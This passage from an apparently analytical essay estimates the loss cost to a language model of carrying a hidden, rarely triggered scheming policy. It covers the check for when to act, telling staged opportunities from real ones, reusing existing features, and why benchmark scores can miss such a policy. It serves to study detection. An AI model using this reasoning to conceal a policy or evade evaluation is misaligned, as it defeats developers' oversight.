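Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating training as a packing problem. A model with limited capacity reaches its lowest loss by storing the information that reduces loss most per bit. Storing one bit about a fact of frequency f reduces loss by f bits per token. The same bit used for web text reduces loss by less as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as 1/M^α, the reduction from one more bit falls as 1/M^(α+1). A fact is worth storing only if its frequency exceeds that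 reduction.

The threshold frequency should therefore fall slightly faster than model size rises, and it did in experiments. Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152, which means a model ten times as large learns facts about 14 times as rare. The Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families showed a similar pattern on questions about Wikipedia subjects, with page views used as a proxy for frequency.

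This is the marginal value of capacity from the toy models, now tested in trained language models. For a very large model, though, capacity may not be what keeps rare facts out. Suppose a trillion-parameter model holds 2 bits per parameter, loses one nat per token to its limited size, and follows the same power law. The threshold would then be about one token in five trillion. A training text of 20 trillion tokens would contain such a fact four times, far fewer than the 100 encounters at which Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached half their full capacity. The model would have room for the fact but too few chances to learn it. (This stretches a law fitted to small models a long way.)

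In the same experiments, when biographies made up 30% of the training text, a 410-million-parameter model's loss on ordinary text rose by 0.05 and its accuracy on standard tests fell by about 2%, even though it learned almost none of the biographies. The model was trained on 30% less ordinary text, which probably explains the damage better than any lack of capacity.

Gu and colleagues made the biographies easier to learn without giving them a larger share of the text. They discarded some of the biographies so that each of the rest appeared more often. Accuracy stayed near zero when they discarded 37.5%, but rose to 40% when they discarded 44%. A model can therefore learn a small set of rare material even when it would learn almost nothing from a larger set with the same share of the text.

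### Which features a network forgets

An added behaviour can also be lost during later training. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues studied this in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026), using toy networks that compressed 50 known features into as few as five dimensions. The networks learned a sequence of tasks, each with its own features, and regularly revisited some examples from earlier tasks. At intervals, the researchers switched on one feature at a time and measured how strongly the network represented it and how much it overlapped with the others.

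Sparser features overlapped more, as in other toy models, but overlap alone didn't cause forgetting. Forgetting was worst for features both weakly represented and heavily overlapped. Strongly represented features were mostly retained, even when they shared directions with many others. Features were also most easily forgotten soon after the network was first trained on them.

The study gives only limited guidance on adding a rare feature to an established network. All features in a given run were equally sparse, so the experiments didn't test how a rare new feature competes with common existing ones. Wasilewski and colleagues measured how strongly features were represented, but didn't directly link this to accuracy. The equation they fitted to the changes also varied between runs, although overlap among weak features was consistently harmful. If the pattern holds in larger models, the new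 set of features is the most likely to be harmed by crowding until training has strengthened it.

### The extra reasoning a schemer needs

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* approaches the same question by looking at what the policy has to do. A schemer has to check whether it is time to act, and also work out that doing well in training serves its long-term aims. Some schemers might also sabotage their developers' work in the meantime, which would require plans and cover stories.

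Carlsmith judges that a schemer's reasoning about whether to play along uses more of a network's resources than a simpler goal could save. The supporting estimate is for a hypothetical network with 1,000 layers that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, and the model does no useful work until it has decided, the decision uses 0.1% of the available compute. Representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

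The assumption that useful work has to wait is doubtful, as Carlsmith acknowledges. A transformer layer runs many operations in parallel, so the network could reason about its aims while working on the task. It could also decide once and store the conclusion, although storing it might take extra parameters. The result of the check is harder to store because the right answer can change with every input.

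In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a reply on an online forum, the author doubts that such costs matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Training puts so little pressure on these models to be brief that a few extra lines of scheming might survive. Predicting the outcome of an experiment, the author gives a 75% chance that a model started off with a short passage of scheming would keep it through a comparable amount of training, even with a mild penalty for length. The author nevertheless thinks scheming is less likely than before, because these models learn most of their reasoning from human text, which rarely shows people scheming while they try hard to solve a maths problem.

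Carlsmith's estimate is about time, and the reply is about how strictly training limits it. Neither covers the effect on the rest of the network, which has three sources: features that are active only when the policy acts, the check that determines when it acts, and any computation the model doesn't already perform.

### Features that are active only when the policy acts

The first increase in loss is small. The earlier estimate was a hundred-millionth of a nat for a feature active on one token in a million. At that rate, a policy with 1,000 such features would add 0.00001 nats, provided the features don't interfere much with one another. If the policy never acts during training, its features add nothing to the loss while they are inactive.

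The policy's features may not stay completely inactive on ordinary inputs. As in Cheung and colleagues' networks, the policy's weights still multiply the activations of those inputs, and anything that gets through is noise. A neuron with a threshold can block most of this noise, which sign flips alone can't do.

A policy that never acts in training is the easiest for a network to accommodate, but it may be the hardest to retain. Nothing strengthens its features, while updates for other purposes keep changing the weights they share. Wasilewski and colleagues' networks forgot most under these conditions.

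### The check for when to act

The check has to run on every input, or at least every one that might contain an opportunity. Its final answer can be as rare as the policy, but the features it uses to reach that answer may be active far more often. By the same estimate, a single feature active on every token would add 0.01 nats, a thousand times as much as the 1,000 rare features together.

A two-stage check would add less interference. A simple detector could flag anything unusual, and a careful assessment would run only after a flag. If the detector fires on one token in 10,000 and the assessment uses 1,000 features, the added interference is about 0.001 nats. That is still a hundred times the interference from the features that carry out the policy.

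The more an opportunity stands out, the simpler its detector can be. Wortsman and colleagues faced a similar problem when they had to identify which of 2,500 tasks an image came from without a label. They blended all the masks, then calculated which mask would make the network's answer more confident if it had a larger share. For shuffled digits, one such calculation on a single image was usually enough, because the tasks looked completely different. For digits rotated in steps of ten degrees, they used 128 images at a time and repeatedly discarded half of the candidate masks. The method fails if the wrong mask produces a confident answer.

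A schemer under close watch would find it harder to check whether an opportunity is real. Carlsmith points out that developers can stage false opportunities, and that a model which puts too much effort into looking for real ones may do worse at its task. The check would be easy if the model waited for an unmistakable opportunity, but one might come too late or never. Some of the work could already be done if the model tracks the relevant facts for ordinary purposes. A model that represents the date, or whether a question looks like an exam, needs only the extra connections to use this information in a new way.

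### Computation the model doesn't already have

Third, a new behaviour takes up parameters. Rarity can't reduce this effect, unlike the first two, because a new computation needs parameters even if it never runs. The scaling law that Gu and colleagues fitted gives a rough estimate of how much this raises the loss. If a trillion-parameter model's limited size adds one nat to its loss, giving up a small share of its parameters adds about 0.283 nats times that share. A thousand new ANDs that share neurons efficiently might take up to 57,000 parameters, and a thousand separate neurons about 25 million.

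| Part of the policy | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 features active on one token in a million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 features for a check that runs on one token in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| One check feature active on every token | 0.01 |
| 1,000 new ANDs with shared neurons | 0.00000002 |
| 1,000 new neurons of its own | 0.000007 |

The last figure is lower than the 0.0002 nats in the previous section because the model here is larger and its loss falls more slowly with size. The first three rows assume that 100 features are active on a typical token. Losing Carlsmith's 0.1% of compute would raise the loss by 0.0003 nats if it had the same effect as losing 0.1% of the parameters.

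A rarely active policy takes less extra capacity if it can reuse features the model already needs for ordinary inputs, and these cover most of what the policy requires. A model has to understand honesty, rewards and human oversight to predict text about them. Carlsmith reasons that if 1% of a trillion parameters represents 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes at most a million parameters. Scheming doesn't add even these, because every capable model stores the concepts anyway. It adds only the connections that turn a concept into a goal. The same applies to planning or predicting how people will react, as long as the policy can use these skills in their existing form.

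According to the forum post, a few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn a base model into a reasoning model, because pretraining has already supplied nearly everything else. Five megabytes is 40 million bits, which would fill 20 million parameters at 2 bits each. The real requirement is probably lower, since a base model can already predict much of such a transcript. By the same formula, a hidden policy that takes up 20 million parameters would cost about 0.000006 nats.

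The more existing features the policy reuses, the more depends on the check. Features that serve both purposes are active on ordinary inputs, so their connections to the policy must stay inactive until the check succeeds.

As in the toy models, training favours removing only the features that the policy can't reuse from the rest of the network. Those features would add so little to the loss that the pressure to remove them would be very weak.

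### What an unchanged score can hide

One can test how much a behaviour tied to a rare trigger lowers a model's performance by comparing its scores on ordinary inputs with those of a model without the behaviour. If the scores match to within measurement error, the loss is small but not necessarily zero. In the shuffled-digits experiment, a network with ten tasks in shared weights scored 97.2%, slightly above the 96.8% of separate networks, so the comparison showed no loss from the nine extra tasks. But with 250 tasks, accuracy was only 61.1%.

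A classifier's answer is its largest output, so noise does no visible harm until another output becomes the largest. But each added task, from the first, reduced the largest output's lead over the others. A language model's test scores also don't show this kind of loss when they count only right and wrong answers.

Chance differences between models can also hide small drops in performance. If two models each answer about 80% of 10,000 questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, their scores can easily differ by a percentage point by chance. In Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter model, accuracy fell by about 2% when loss rose by 0.05. At that rate, a one-point difference could hide a rise of almost 0.03 nats, which is larger than any figure in the table above. Measuring loss directly on the same text is more sensitive, but two training runs that differ only in their random starting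 points also end with slightly different losses.

The choice of ordinary inputs also matters, because if rare features interfere mostly with one another, as in Liu, Liu and Gore's toy model, the damage would fall on obscure facts and unusual combinations that standard tests seldom include. The comparison model also needs the same amount of extra training, without the trigger. Otherwise, benefits from that training could offset the harm from adding the behaviour, and forgetting caused by the training could be mistaken for interference.
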